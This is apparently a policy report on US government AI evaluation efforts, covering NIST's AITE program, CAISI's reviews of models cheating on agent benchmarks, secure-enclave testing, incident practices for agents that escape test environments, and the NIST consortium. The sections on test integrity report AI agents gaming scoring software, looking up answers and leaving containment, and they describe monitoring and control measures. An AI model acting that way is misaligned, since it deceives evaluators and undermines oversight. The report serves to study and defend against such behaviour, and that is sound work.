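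But a program that works in a testbed may fail on an ordinary farm or street. Research farms have reliable sensors, fast networks and staff who know what the software is supposed to do, while on an ordinary farm the connection may drop every afternoon. Ordinary farmers have little other evidence to go on. Few farm technologies are well tested, according to the grant description for Cornell's farm testbed, as reproduced on HigherGov, a database of federal awards.

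Cost limits the number of sites. The Department of Agriculture gave Cornell's farm testbed $4.3 million. NSF put $5 million into remote testing at Mcity, according to the University of Michigan's *$5M to enable remote, next-generation autonomous vehicle testing at Mcity* (2022). Each amount is more than twice the total NSF awarded for all its AI-ready testbed plans.

Even a well-funded site has trouble measuring rare accidents. If a self-driving car has *r* injury crashes per mile, its chance of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−rm). A safety claim with 95 percent confidence requires that chance to fall to 5 percent, which takes about 3/*r* miles. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, the car would need to drive about three million miles without one to show that it was at least as safe. At 200 miles a day on a test track, that would take about 41 years.

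Researchers can save time by staging dangerous situations. NSF's *Mcity 2* says that most research ideas in this field have been tried only in simulation. It describes an augmented-reality test site that can surround a real car with simulated traffic. If a dummy pedestrian steps out 300 times and the car always stops, the car's failure rate in that situation is probably below 1 percent. To turn this into a crash rate, researchers would also need to know how often pedestrians step out like that on real roads.

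Field trials are also slow. The planning grants end in July 2027, 32 months after the proposals were due, and NSF doesn't appear to have invited proposals for full testbeds yet. Even if NSF invited them immediately, a farm testbed would probably not report results from a harvest before 2028. Like a long uplift study, a three-season trial could produce valid results about a product that is no longer sold.

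Testbeds could still be very useful for checking cheaper tests. Suppose researchers run five fertilizer programs in a computer simulation and then on real plots. A simulation unrelated to real farming would have a 1 in 120 chance of ranking all five in the same order as the real plots, compared with 1 in 6 if there were only three programs. A match on all five would therefore be good evidence that the simulation works, at least for similar programs, and developers could use it to screen new versions in an afternoon.

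That use depends on the testbed publishing the results of all five programs, including the ones that wasted fertilizer. A company that paid for its own trial might refuse to have its results published. If NSF funds full testbeds, it could make publication a condition of using them, as the White House proposed for the sandboxes.

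## Secret test data and secure test environments

Benchmark questions are often on a public website, so a model may be trained on them or look them up during the test. A fertilizer program, by contrast, can be tested on next season's harvest, which its developer can't have used in training. An agent may also find a way to get a passing score from the scoring software without doing the task. In 2026, NIST began a testing program with hidden questions and helped write advice on keeping agents inside their test environments.

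### Questions the model has already seen

Training contamination means that test questions were among the data a model learned from. Suppose the benefits office gave its supplier 60 of its 200 test letters during an earlier trial, and the supplier trained the letter-sorting model on them. The model gets those 60 right from memory and 80 percent of the other 140, for a total of 172, or 86 percent. In general, if a share *s* of the questions leaked, the model remembers all of those answers, and its true accuracy is *a*, then

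score = *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*

The office could look for the leak by testing the model on 200 new letters, where it would score about 80 percent. But the margin of error on the difference between two tests of that size is about ±7 points, so a six-point drop could be due to chance. Keeping the letters secret from the start is much easier.

Contamination is also hard to measure in published results. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on public science questions but fell far behind on CAISI's private programming test. Contamination could explain that pattern, but the two tests cover different skills, and DeepSeek's model may just be worse at programming. A cleaner comparison would use old public questions and new secret ones written by the same people under the same rules.

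### Getting credit without doing the task

There are better numbers on cheating during the test. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which NIST published in late 2025, CAISI staff built an AI tool to search transcripts of their past tests for cheating. They defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. The definition depends on the evaluators' intent, so CAISI didn't have to determine whether a model knew it was breaking a rule.

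| Benchmark | Subject | How models got credit | Share of runs (at least) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | Found answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | Found later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | Passed the checks without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Exploiting known security flaws | Caused the expected effect by other means | 4.8% |

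People confirmed every case, but the tool may have missed others, so the figures are minimums. They are also averages over several models. In NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, all five cases in the third row come from one of the five models, OpenAI's o4-mini, which cheated on about 1 percent of its 498 tasks.

Even the 4.8 percent can matter more than it seems, because it is a share of all runs, not just successful ones. If a model passed 20 percent of its CVE-Bench runs and cheated in 4.8 percent of all runs, cheating would account for almost a quarter of its passes. CVE-Bench was also the only one of the three benchmarks with private tasks, which stop a model from finding the answers but don't fix faulty scoring software.

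Attempts were far more common than successes. Every model CAISI examined on Cybench tried to guess an answer at least once, and none of the guesses worked. The models in the review date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at finding loopholes. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. It also cites a case in which performance fell by about 15 percent after the testing company Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many benchmarks.

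CAISI suggests that evaluators use AI tools to help read transcripts, close loopholes, and state the rules in the prompt. It also wants evaluators to agree on which tools an agent may use for each benchmark. Otherwise laboratories will differ on whether to allow web searches, and a model that does the task as intended will rank below one that doesn't.

### How the AI Technology Evaluation works

NIST (2026) announced its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July 2026. The program belongs to NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not to CAISI. It relies on volunteers and works like this:

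1. A data provider submits an original dataset that nobody else can get, along with a task to perform on it.
2. NIST publishes a specification of the task and the scoring rule but keeps the data in a "sequestered" environment, closed to model developers.
3. A model provider accepts the participation agreement and submits a model. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows.
4. NIST runs the test and calculates a score with a margin of error.
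5. The score goes on a public leaderboard with the names of the model, dataset and task. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the submitting organization's name is public too, and NIST will update its summary reports at least once a year.

The data provider learns how leading models do on its own problem without running a test, which would suit an agency with good data and no testing staff. The benefits office could in principle submit letters, and NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, the government's category for sensitive material that isn't secret. But in the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly for how easy they are to add, and letters full of medical details would be hard to add.

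Both providers have to trust NIST, because it holds the questions and the models. Data owners may find this easier than the developers of closed frontier models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are worth billions of dollars. A leaderboard without those models would be much less useful to buyers.

Hidden data can also leak through the scores. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model and reports only the best result. If each version had a true accuracy of 92 percent and their errors were unrelated, the best score on a test of 200 letters would be three or four points too high by luck alone. NIST will need to limit repeat submissions or show how many there were.

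NIST (2026) plans four phases in its road map, ending with "hundreds" of tasks, but gives no dates. The program started with three tests and one model.

### The first three tests

All three tests are for vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Lower scores in the table are better. The fourth column gives the score for a fixed answer given regardless of the images. The last column comes from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, which in mid-August listed only one model, an unnamed open model from fall 2025.

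| Test | Task | Items | Fixed answer | Example model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantum science | Give the probabilities that an image shows no quantum dot, one or two | 641 | 0.22 at most | 0.27 |
| Genomics | Decide whether a list of genetic variants matches an image of DNA data | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

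Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons, and researchers want to automate the slow work of tuning them. In this test, NIST (2026) scores a model by averaging the squared differences between its three probabilities and the correct ones, so lower scores are better. A model that always answered one third for all three would score at most ((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²)/3, or 0.22. The example model scored worse than that, even allowing for its margin of error.

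The example model also did worse than a coin toss in genomics. NIST (2026) averages how often the model accepts a list with mistakes in it and how often it rejects a correct one. Guessing would give an average error rate of 0.5, and the likely range for the model's score is 0.549 to 0.572, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Reversing all its answers would lower the score to 0.44. The model may have picked up something real in the images and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, or it may have misunderstood the question.

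The public safety score looks excellent but has a puzzle in it. The formula that NIST (2026) published is

score = miss rate + β × false alarm rate

where β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − *p*)/*p*, and *p* is the assumed share of cases with a real emergency, 1 percent. NIST sets the cost of a false alarm at 20 and the cost of a miss at 1, so β is 20 × 99 = 1,980. With at most 3,000 chances for a false alarm, a single one would add at least 0.66 to the score. The example model scored 0.07, so under this formula it can't have raised any.

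That is possible, but NIST seems more likely to have reversed the two costs somewhere. A false alarm makes a dispatcher look at some pictures, while a missed emergency could lead to a death. With the costs swapped, β is 4.95, and a model that missed 2 percent of emergencies and raised false alarms in 1 percent of the other cases would score 0.07.

The images date from April 2026, so a model from fall 2025 can't have trained on them, at least not in this form, and experts can establish the right answers with some confidence. But few agencies tune quantum dots, and none of the three tests covers agents, computer code or long documents, where contamination and cheating have caused the most trouble. The public safety videos are scripted and mostly filmed from a distance. Two of the tests use one fixed prompt for every image, so a low score may partly reflect poor prompting. NIST warns against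 expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

### Testing a model without exchanging secrets

When an outside evaluator tests a closed model, it usually sends its questions to the developer's computers. The developer can then see the questions, so the test is no longer secret. The developer also won't send its model to the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect the evaluator's secrets especially poorly.

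CAISI is looking for a way around this with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes free software for computing on data that stays private. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research agreement in March. The partners plan to use OpenMined's PySyft software and turn what they learn into voluntary standards and best practices, including ones for measuring uplift at work.

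One method OpenMined has tried uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. In a simplified version of such a test, the evaluator and the developer first agree on the program that will run it. The enclave's hardware produces a signed record of the program it has loaded. If the record matches the agreed program, the developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and releases only what the two sides agreed to release, such as the total score.

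OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small test on specialized Nvidia chips that used a public model in place of Anthropic's own, and neither side had a real secret to protect. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported a pilot with its Gemini model in which the evaluator couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls this the first work of its kind.

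The pilots are good evidence that the method works on a real frontier model, but weaker evidence that an agency could afford it. Both sides need engineers who can check the agreed program line by line, and the chips must support enclaves. The 2024 pilot used GPT-2, which is small enough to run on a laptop, so its running costs are a poor guide to those of a frontier model.

Enclaves also leave some problems unsolved:

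- The evaluator has to trust whoever makes the enclave. Google's pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluator relied partly on technology from the company it was testing.
- A developer could submit a more careful version of the model than its customers get, unless the evaluator can match the two.
- Transcripts are the best defense against cheating, but a developer may agree to release only scores.
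- An agent that needs the internet for its task has to reach outside the enclave, and its requests can reveal the questions.

The benefits office would not have these problems if it bought a model that ran on its own computers, because it could then test the model without sending its letters to anyone.

### Keeping agents inside the test

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and reached outside systems. The White House's new AI task force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately, as Hoefer recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The task force put a senior defense official in charge of designing the reporting process.

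On 16 October, a day after that appointment, CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is for organizations, including outside evaluators, that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes the emphasis on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, which testers use to find out the worst a model could do.

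A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could easily have become one. Suppose the benefits office tests an agent that finds gaps in claimants' files and writes to ask for the missing forms. If the agent gets past the test's limits and writes to a real claimant without being told to, that is a control incident. If it does so because it followed an instruction hidden in a letter, the agencies count the action as instructed, and the office has an ordinary security problem.

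The table applies the five stages to that test.

| Stage | Practices | At the benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | Technical controls; ready staff | Use invented files and a mail server with no outside connection |
| Detect | Monitoring; checks on the monitors | Watch for outgoing mail, and send a fake message to see whether the alarm works |
| Respond | Evidence; shutdown | Stop the agent and save its logs |
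| Recover | Stronger containment before a restart | Close the gap and try to get through it again |
| Report | Affected parties, government, public | Tell the claimant, notify the government and publish an account |

An agent should get only the information and tools its task requires, and should run on computers that testers discard after one use. Testers should block internet access except to approved addresses, and route that traffic through a monitored gateway. They should pay special attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved. They should also assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the test environment, and have a way to stop an agent quickly.

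Staff preparation includes drills, criteria for judging an incident's severity, and a way for outsiders to report incidents. The reporting channel is easy to overlook, but a claimant who gets a strange letter may know about an incident before the testers do, and can alert them only if someone is available to take the call.

Several of these controls would also reduce cheating. CAISI had let agents use the internet during SWE-bench Verified to install software they needed, and some found the solutions there. But a test without internet access is less realistic, because programmers have it at work. The agencies also want testers to state the limits of the task clearly. Stating them could change the result of a test of whether an agent behaves well without being told to, so those testers would have to rely more on physical barriers.

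The weakest point is the threshold for reporting. The agencies leave a common severity scoring system to future work and, for now, ask each organization to write its own criteria. Two laboratories could have the same incident, and one might notify the government while the other recorded it as a near-miss. The task force said developers "must" disclose, but the practice of notifying the government is voluntary, like the other nine practices. In its November workshop report, NIST proposed exploring further resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, and a shared severity scale with worked examples would be a good start.

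### Secret questions and outside checks

Secret tests are harder to game, but people who rely on the results have to take more on trust. Nobody outside NIST can find out why the example model did worse than a coin toss in genomics. Readers can question the public safety costs only because NIST published the formula, and they would need the error rates behind the score to settle the question.

Openness has helped evaluators repair tests. The developers of CVE-Bench found technical loopholes in their public benchmark and released a corrected version, which CAISI planned to adopt for its own partly private benchmark. Researchers could find the errors in τ-bench's airline tasks only because they could read the tasks. Only the owners of a hidden test could discover a faulty answer key, and AITE's internal checks vary. Four experts independently inspected all the labeled diagrams in the quantum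 test, while an expert spot-checked the genomics test.

In an enclave, another laboratory could run the hidden test on its own model and confirm the model's published score without seeing the questions. That would catch arithmetic mistakes, but not bad questions or a wrong answer key.

For high-stakes tests, such as those for dangerous skills, the benefits of secrecy outweigh its drawbacks, and an auditor with the right clearance can read the questions. For ordinary tasks, NIST could release a sample. If it published 1,000 of its 10,000 genomics images with their answers and used the rest for scoring, the margin of error on the example model's score would grow from about ±1.1 points to ±1.2. Any geneticist could then check the answers, and any developer could examine the model's mistakes.

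## Meetings, the NIST consortium and international exchange

If NIST published some of its hidden questions, outsiders could find mistakes in that one test. But testers also learn things they are unlikely to publish. The benefits office, for example, found that stamps on its old letters gave away the answers, and any agency that tests AI on archived paperwork could have the same problem. The White House recommended sharing such lessons through meetings hosted by CAISI at least twice a year and through a consortium of outside organizations.

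### The twice-yearly meetings

The plan's third action calls for CAISI to host meetings of federal agencies and researchers on building AI evaluations. CAISI should have held at least two by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan came out. There appears to be no public record of even one that clearly fits this description, though several events came close.

| Date | Event | Host | Attendance | How it differs from the plan |
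| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Meeting in San Diego on automated evaluations | CAISI | Not published | No other federal agency mentioned |
| By March 2026 | Workshop on classifying the tools that AI agents use | CAISI | Not published | Narrower subject |
| March 2026 | Webinar on international AI standards | NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Over 1,700 registered | Different host and subject |
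| Spring 2026 (planned) | Online roundtables on barriers to AI adoption | CAISI and OSTP | Not published | Different subject |
| 7 April 2026 | Webinar on checking the work of AI agents | NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Over 1,000 registered | Different host |
| 14 May 2026 | Workshop on AI incidents | NIST's cybersecurity and privacy program | Over 400 took part | Different host and subject |

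The San Diego meeting best matches the plan. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI brought together foreign government testers, companies and technical organizations alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They discussed good practice and open questions in automated evaluation, and the International Network published a list of both in February. The meeting would fit the plan completely if staff from other federal agencies also attended.

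When NIST presented its AI work to its advisory committee in March 2026, it listed only the two webinars under this action, not the San Diego event (NIST, 2026). It also shortened the recommendation on the slide, leaving out the meeting frequency, CAISI's role and the federal agencies. An auditor could count two meetings (San Diego and the April webinar) or none, depending on how strict they were.

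The April webinar did at least deal with building evaluations. Its subject was a way to check whether an AI agent's sources support what it writes, which NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* explains. Suppose an agent at the benefits office drafts a letter refusing a claim and cites section 12 of the rulebook. A second language model, called a probe, compares the letter with section 12 and answers three questions under a strict marking scheme:

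- Faithfulness: does section 12 say what the letter claims?
- Completeness: did the letter leave out part of it, such as an exception?
- Sufficiency: is section 12 enough to justify a refusal?

The probe's verdicts and reasons go into a record that a caseworker can read later. NIST released the code, so an agency can try this on its own documents. The probe can make mistakes too, so the office should check some of its verdicts by hand. It examines only the citations in the letter, so it could miss a rule in section 30 that the agent never cited.

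NIST's webinar notice, *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems*, invited participants to describe their own measurement problems during and after the event. That allows some exchange, but a webinar with a thousand registrants is a poor place for an official to admit that a test was faulty, and twenty testers meeting in person would probably learn more from each other.

The May workshop on incidents had the right mix of participants, from government, industry and universities. They discussed attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunctions or unintended actions, including how organizations could share information about incidents. Such information is useful to testers because an incident often exposes something that a test missed, but the discussion was not about how to build tests. CAISI's roundtables with OSTP were further from that subject, though NIST planned to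 use them to choose evaluation projects that would lower barriers to AI adoption in health care, finance and education. CAISI also presented at NIST cybersecurity events. At one in May, its head of agent security described its work on agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an agent (NIST, 2026).

Agencies also exchange methods in private. CAISI chairs a task force on testing AI for national security risks. Its members include the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, but not outside researchers or the agencies that pay benefits or collect taxes. Outside government, Brookings and Carnegie Mellon University started a series of meetings in 2025 on evaluating AI agents, with people from universities, companies, government and civil society. Those meetings resemble what the White House wanted, but no federal agency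 is responsible for continuing them.

Even a well-run meeting would start slowly, because the agencies in GAO's review had not systematically collected their lessons and would have to rely on memory. CAISI could ask each agency to bring a one-page account of one test that went wrong, then publish the accounts without names.

### Joining the consortium

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 and published its first list of members in February 2024. By February 2025 it had closed the group to new members and expected to take applications again later that year. It reopened the group on 29 May 2026 as the NIST AI Consortium. In its official notice, NIST (2026) wrote that the Action Plan had "mandated" the new work, a stronger word than the plan's "recommended".

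An organization applies with a letter of interest that sets out its role, its expertise, and the products or data it would contribute. There is no deadline, and NIST expects to review applications about twice a year. It screens applicants and accepts them in the order they apply. Membership is open to foreign organizations but not to individuals.

A successful applicant signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research with a federal laboratory. Organizations that can't legally sign one may get a different agreement. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the contract must name everyone who takes part, even a colleague who helps for a week. New team members can't take part until NIST returns a signed amendment. NIST needs to know who has access to shared data, but these requirements will discourage an organization from bringing in a specialist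 for a single question.

NIST still describes the consortium as a group of more than 280 organizations, but its member list of 20 October 2026 has about 190 entries. The missing third may not have left, since existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new goals and some may still have been completing the paperwork. Turnover could also be larger than the totals suggest. Only seven of the 22 organizations under "A" on the original list (NIST, 2024) were still there in October, though one letter is a small sample. Accenture, the chipmaker AMD and the AFL-CIO's technology institute were among those missing.

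The remaining members still cover most of the field. They include AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, companies that use AI in other industries, such as the tractor maker Deere, and advocacy groups such as the National Fair Housing Alliance. This mix is the consortium's main strength, because a shared method is more useful if both developers and their critics have tried it. The only federal agency on the list is CISA, the cybersecurity agency. The list includes the State of Kansas's technology office but no federal department that buys AI for public services.

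### The six task groups

| Task group | What NIST wants from it |
| --- | --- |
| Testing standard | Work on the zero draft of a general testing standard |
| Annotation for risks and validity | Tools for assessing AI's risks and effects, for use in NIST's ARIA program |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | A ranked list of gaps and open questions in evaluation science |
| BENGAL | Ways to reduce misinformation, leaks, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models |
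| Documentation cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Exchange of new methods for measuring AI in these fields |

BENGAL is joint work with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, to make language models safe enough for intelligence analysts. NIST is restarting the chemical and biological group from the old consortium.

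The benefits office would probably get the most from the documentation cards. Each supplier can write its model card in its own way. With a standard template, the office could compare two cards and see, for example, that only one supplier had tested its model on scanned letters.

The third group is the closest to a general science of evaluation, but a list of gaps would add little by itself because Weidinger and colleagues, Bean and colleagues and others have already described many of them. Ranking the gaps could still help if NSF or the Department of Energy used the ranking to decide which research to fund.

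None of the six groups appears to have published anything under the new name by early December. NIST expected the work to "resume in earnest" only in August 2026, so four months without publications isn't strong evidence of a problem. Two of the groups also took over projects that already had results (the 2025 outline of the testing standard and the ARIA pilot). The more lasting problem is that outsiders may not be able to tell when a group has fallen behind, because NIST promises the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes only to consortium members.

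The old consortium had the same problem. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too harsh, because in December 2024 NIST described members' contributions to its guide on the risks of generative AI, to methods for evaluating chemical and biological misuse, and to work on safeguards. But NIST's own summary doesn't show who did the work or whether anyone objected.

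### From safety to innovation and adoption

When NIST announced the new name, it said the consortium would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, said the agency wanted to expand its measurement work by drawing on a broader community. The consortium's official purpose is now to find techniques and metrics that "promote the development and use of AI".

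FedScoop saw the new name as part of the Trump administration's move away from safety, after the renaming of the AI Safety Institute a year earlier. The National, a newspaper, connected it with the 2024 Republican platform, which promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI because it "hinders AI innovation". It is hard to read the removal of "safety" as anything but a political signal.

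The effect on the work is less clear. Three of the six groups deal directly with risks, including chemical and biological misuse, which is among the gravest. BENGAL covers misinformation, although the Action Plan told NIST to remove references to it from its AI Risk Management Framework. However, none of the new groups is specifically about safeguards against the misuse of AI models, which was one of the three areas of work NIST highlighted in 2024.

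The stated purpose could also influence what the groups choose to measure. A group with time to develop only one metric could measure how many minutes a caseworker saves by using AI or how often she accepts a wrong suggestion. Time saved would be more useful for persuading other offices to adopt AI, while the frequency of accepted mistakes would be more useful for deciding whether they should. Good measurement needs both, and a trustworthy measure of mistakes probably also helps adoption in the long run, since buyers distrust products for which they see only good results. Still, a group meant to promote AI use has a reason to measure time saved first.

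### What members may say

Under the amended agreement, members may make only one public statement about the consortium, and NIST supplies the wording. A member can say that it is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science, that NIST doesn't evaluate commercial products in the consortium, and that NIST endorses none. NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action", which it doesn't define, against members who say more. Members may share NIST's published posts about the consortium's work, but they must send NIST drafts of opinion articles and other outside pieces for clearance.

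Part of this is justified, because a supplier could use its membership to suggest that NIST had approved its letter-sorting model, and a purchasing office might believe it. Confidentiality can also make discussion franker, since a developer is more likely to describe a failed test if competitors can't repeat it to journalists.

But the rule goes much further than either reason requires. NIST could forbid members only from claiming its endorsement and from revealing what others said in confidence. As the rule stands, METR couldn't say publicly that a task group had not met for three months, or that the group had ignored a serious objection to a test. A university researcher couldn't explain to the benefits office why the group had chosen one template over another. NIST promised on its consortium page that the work would be "open and transparent", but under this rule the public learns only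 what NIST decides to release.

The rule's scope is uncertain because NIST doesn't specify which opinion articles members have to submit. If it means only articles about the consortium, members can still criticize federal AI policy freely. The National Fair Housing Alliance and the Center for Democracy & Technology, both on the October list, had criticized it earlier in 2026, but their comments concerned other documents and so don't show how far the rule extends. If NIST means any article about AI testing, it would be reviewing its critics' work before publication. NIST could clarify this in the FAQs.

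NIST already has a better model for openness in its advisory committee, for whose March meeting it published a video, the slides, and minutes with attendees' names. The consortium's task groups may need more privacy, but publishing agendas, dates and short summaries without names would not reveal any company's secrets.

### The International Network

CAISI has had more visible results abroad. It founded the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in November 2024, when both organizations had "safety" in their names. The members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus the European Union. By the end of July 2026, the Network had published two documents on automated evaluation: the list of practices and open questions from the San Diego meeting, and a longer guide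 for outside evaluators.

The International Network's guide builds on NIST's draft benchmark practices. It also refers evaluators to CAISI's research on cheating and to a joint paper by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute on reading test logs. The guide probably gives CAISI more influence over how other governments test AI than it could get through a standards committee, where a text can take years to finish.

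Some of the guide's advice matters especially when countries share results. For example, evaluators should state how they combine several answers to the same question. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of answering any question correctly, and an evaluator asks each question five times. Averaging all the answers gives a score of 60 percent. Counting a question as correct if most of its five answers are right gives 68 percent, and counting it as correct if at least one is right gives 99 percent. A government that reads "99 percent" in another country's report needs to know which method the evaluators used.

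The Network also wants evaluators to check AI graders against human ones, and mentions a technique called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the corrected score is

corrected score = AI grader's average on the large set + average of (human mark − AI mark) on a small set

Suppose an AI grader marks 1,000 of a chatbot's answers about benefits rules and accepts 80 percent. Caseworkers and the grader then both mark another 100. The grader accepts eight answers that the caseworkers reject and rejects two that they accept, so its acceptance rate is 6 points too high. The corrected score is 74 percent, with a margin of error of about ±6.6 points, compared with about ±8.6 from the caseworkers' 100 marks alone. The AI grader's marks can therefore improve the estimate without anyone having to assume they are all correct.

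But the guide covers only a small part of the field. The Network left out agent tests, red-teaming, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also left out advice on building new tests and interpreting results. It chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them. That is reasonable for a first guide, but governments will need to compare results on agents and dangerous skills too. The Network also left open which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize, which is probably the most practical question for most agencies.

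The members don't all have the same goals for this work. CAISI's stated aims in the Network include promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. It must also defend American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation, while the European Union, a fellow member, regulates those companies' models. According to the guide, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

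This conflict is smaller over test methods than over rules. An American developer that must satisfy European regulators would save money if one well-documented test served both markets, and CAISI can help design that test while opposing the regulation. Agreeing on a pass mark would be harder, and the Network's guide doesn't propose one.

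## The government's own model tests and how much it publishes

CAISI also tests models itself. Between September 2025 and July 2026, it published at least five evaluations, all of Chinese models. This follows from the Action Plan, in which the White House asked CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models where appropriate. The White House also wanted American models tested for national security risks, but didn't ask CAISI to publish those results.

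### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. CAISI mainly wanted to measure how far it lagged behind the best American models. It chose nine benchmarks in five fields and committed to the list in advance, so it couldn't drop a test because DeepSeek did well on it. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

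| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | none | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Answer expert science questions | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
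| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve contest mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve contest mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve contest mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Combined score | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are not public. CAISI built PortBench. The ARC Prize Foundation owns the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and calls the set "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen it. GPT-5.4 mini's score is missing because its run had technical problems.

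CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on cloud computers with the settings the company recommends. To check the setup, the testers ran GPQA-Diamond and reproduced DeepSeek's published score. For tasks that required tools, every model got the same simple agent software, which lets a model reason, use a tool, read the result and repeat the cycle.

The agent's budget was 1 million "weighted tokens" on PortBench and the hacking puzzles, and half that on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 gives the formula:

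weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

If an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads a million different ones, many of them repeatedly, for a total input of 20 million, it uses 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens. The budget therefore allows more work than its size implies, although the UK AI Security Institute's experiments suggest that hacking scores would still have risen with a larger one.

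DeepSeek scored 33 to 39 points below GPT-5.5 on the first three benchmarks in the table, but was never more than 7 points behind on the other six. Contamination of the public tests probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because DeepSeek did worst on the hacking puzzles, which come from a public platform. The older tests may also be too easy to separate good models, since all four models scored at least 90 percent on all three mathematics contests.

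CAISI's main finding was that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the American frontier by about eight months. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so if the American frontier took eight months to gain those points, it rose by almost 60 points a month. At that rate, the margin of ±28 points on DeepSeek's combined score equals only about two weeks of progress, much less than the six-month difference between CAISI's estimate and the one that DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks implied. CAISI reasonably gave the five fields equal weight, but a buyer who needs only mathematics would find almost no lag.

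This report gave no margins of error for individual scores. CAISI's July report gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's PortBench score a standard error of 5.4 points. If Opus 4.6's standard error was about 4 points, as its successor Opus 4.8's was, the 16-point gap between DeepSeek and Opus 4.6 has a margin of error of roughly ±13 points. DeepSeek was probably behind, but perhaps by only a few points. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's score on the hacking puzzles from a subset of them.

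CAISI compared DeepSeek's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model with similar performance and prices. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. The comparison includes only tasks that both models solved, but a benefits office would also pay for failed attempts.

### The other four evaluations

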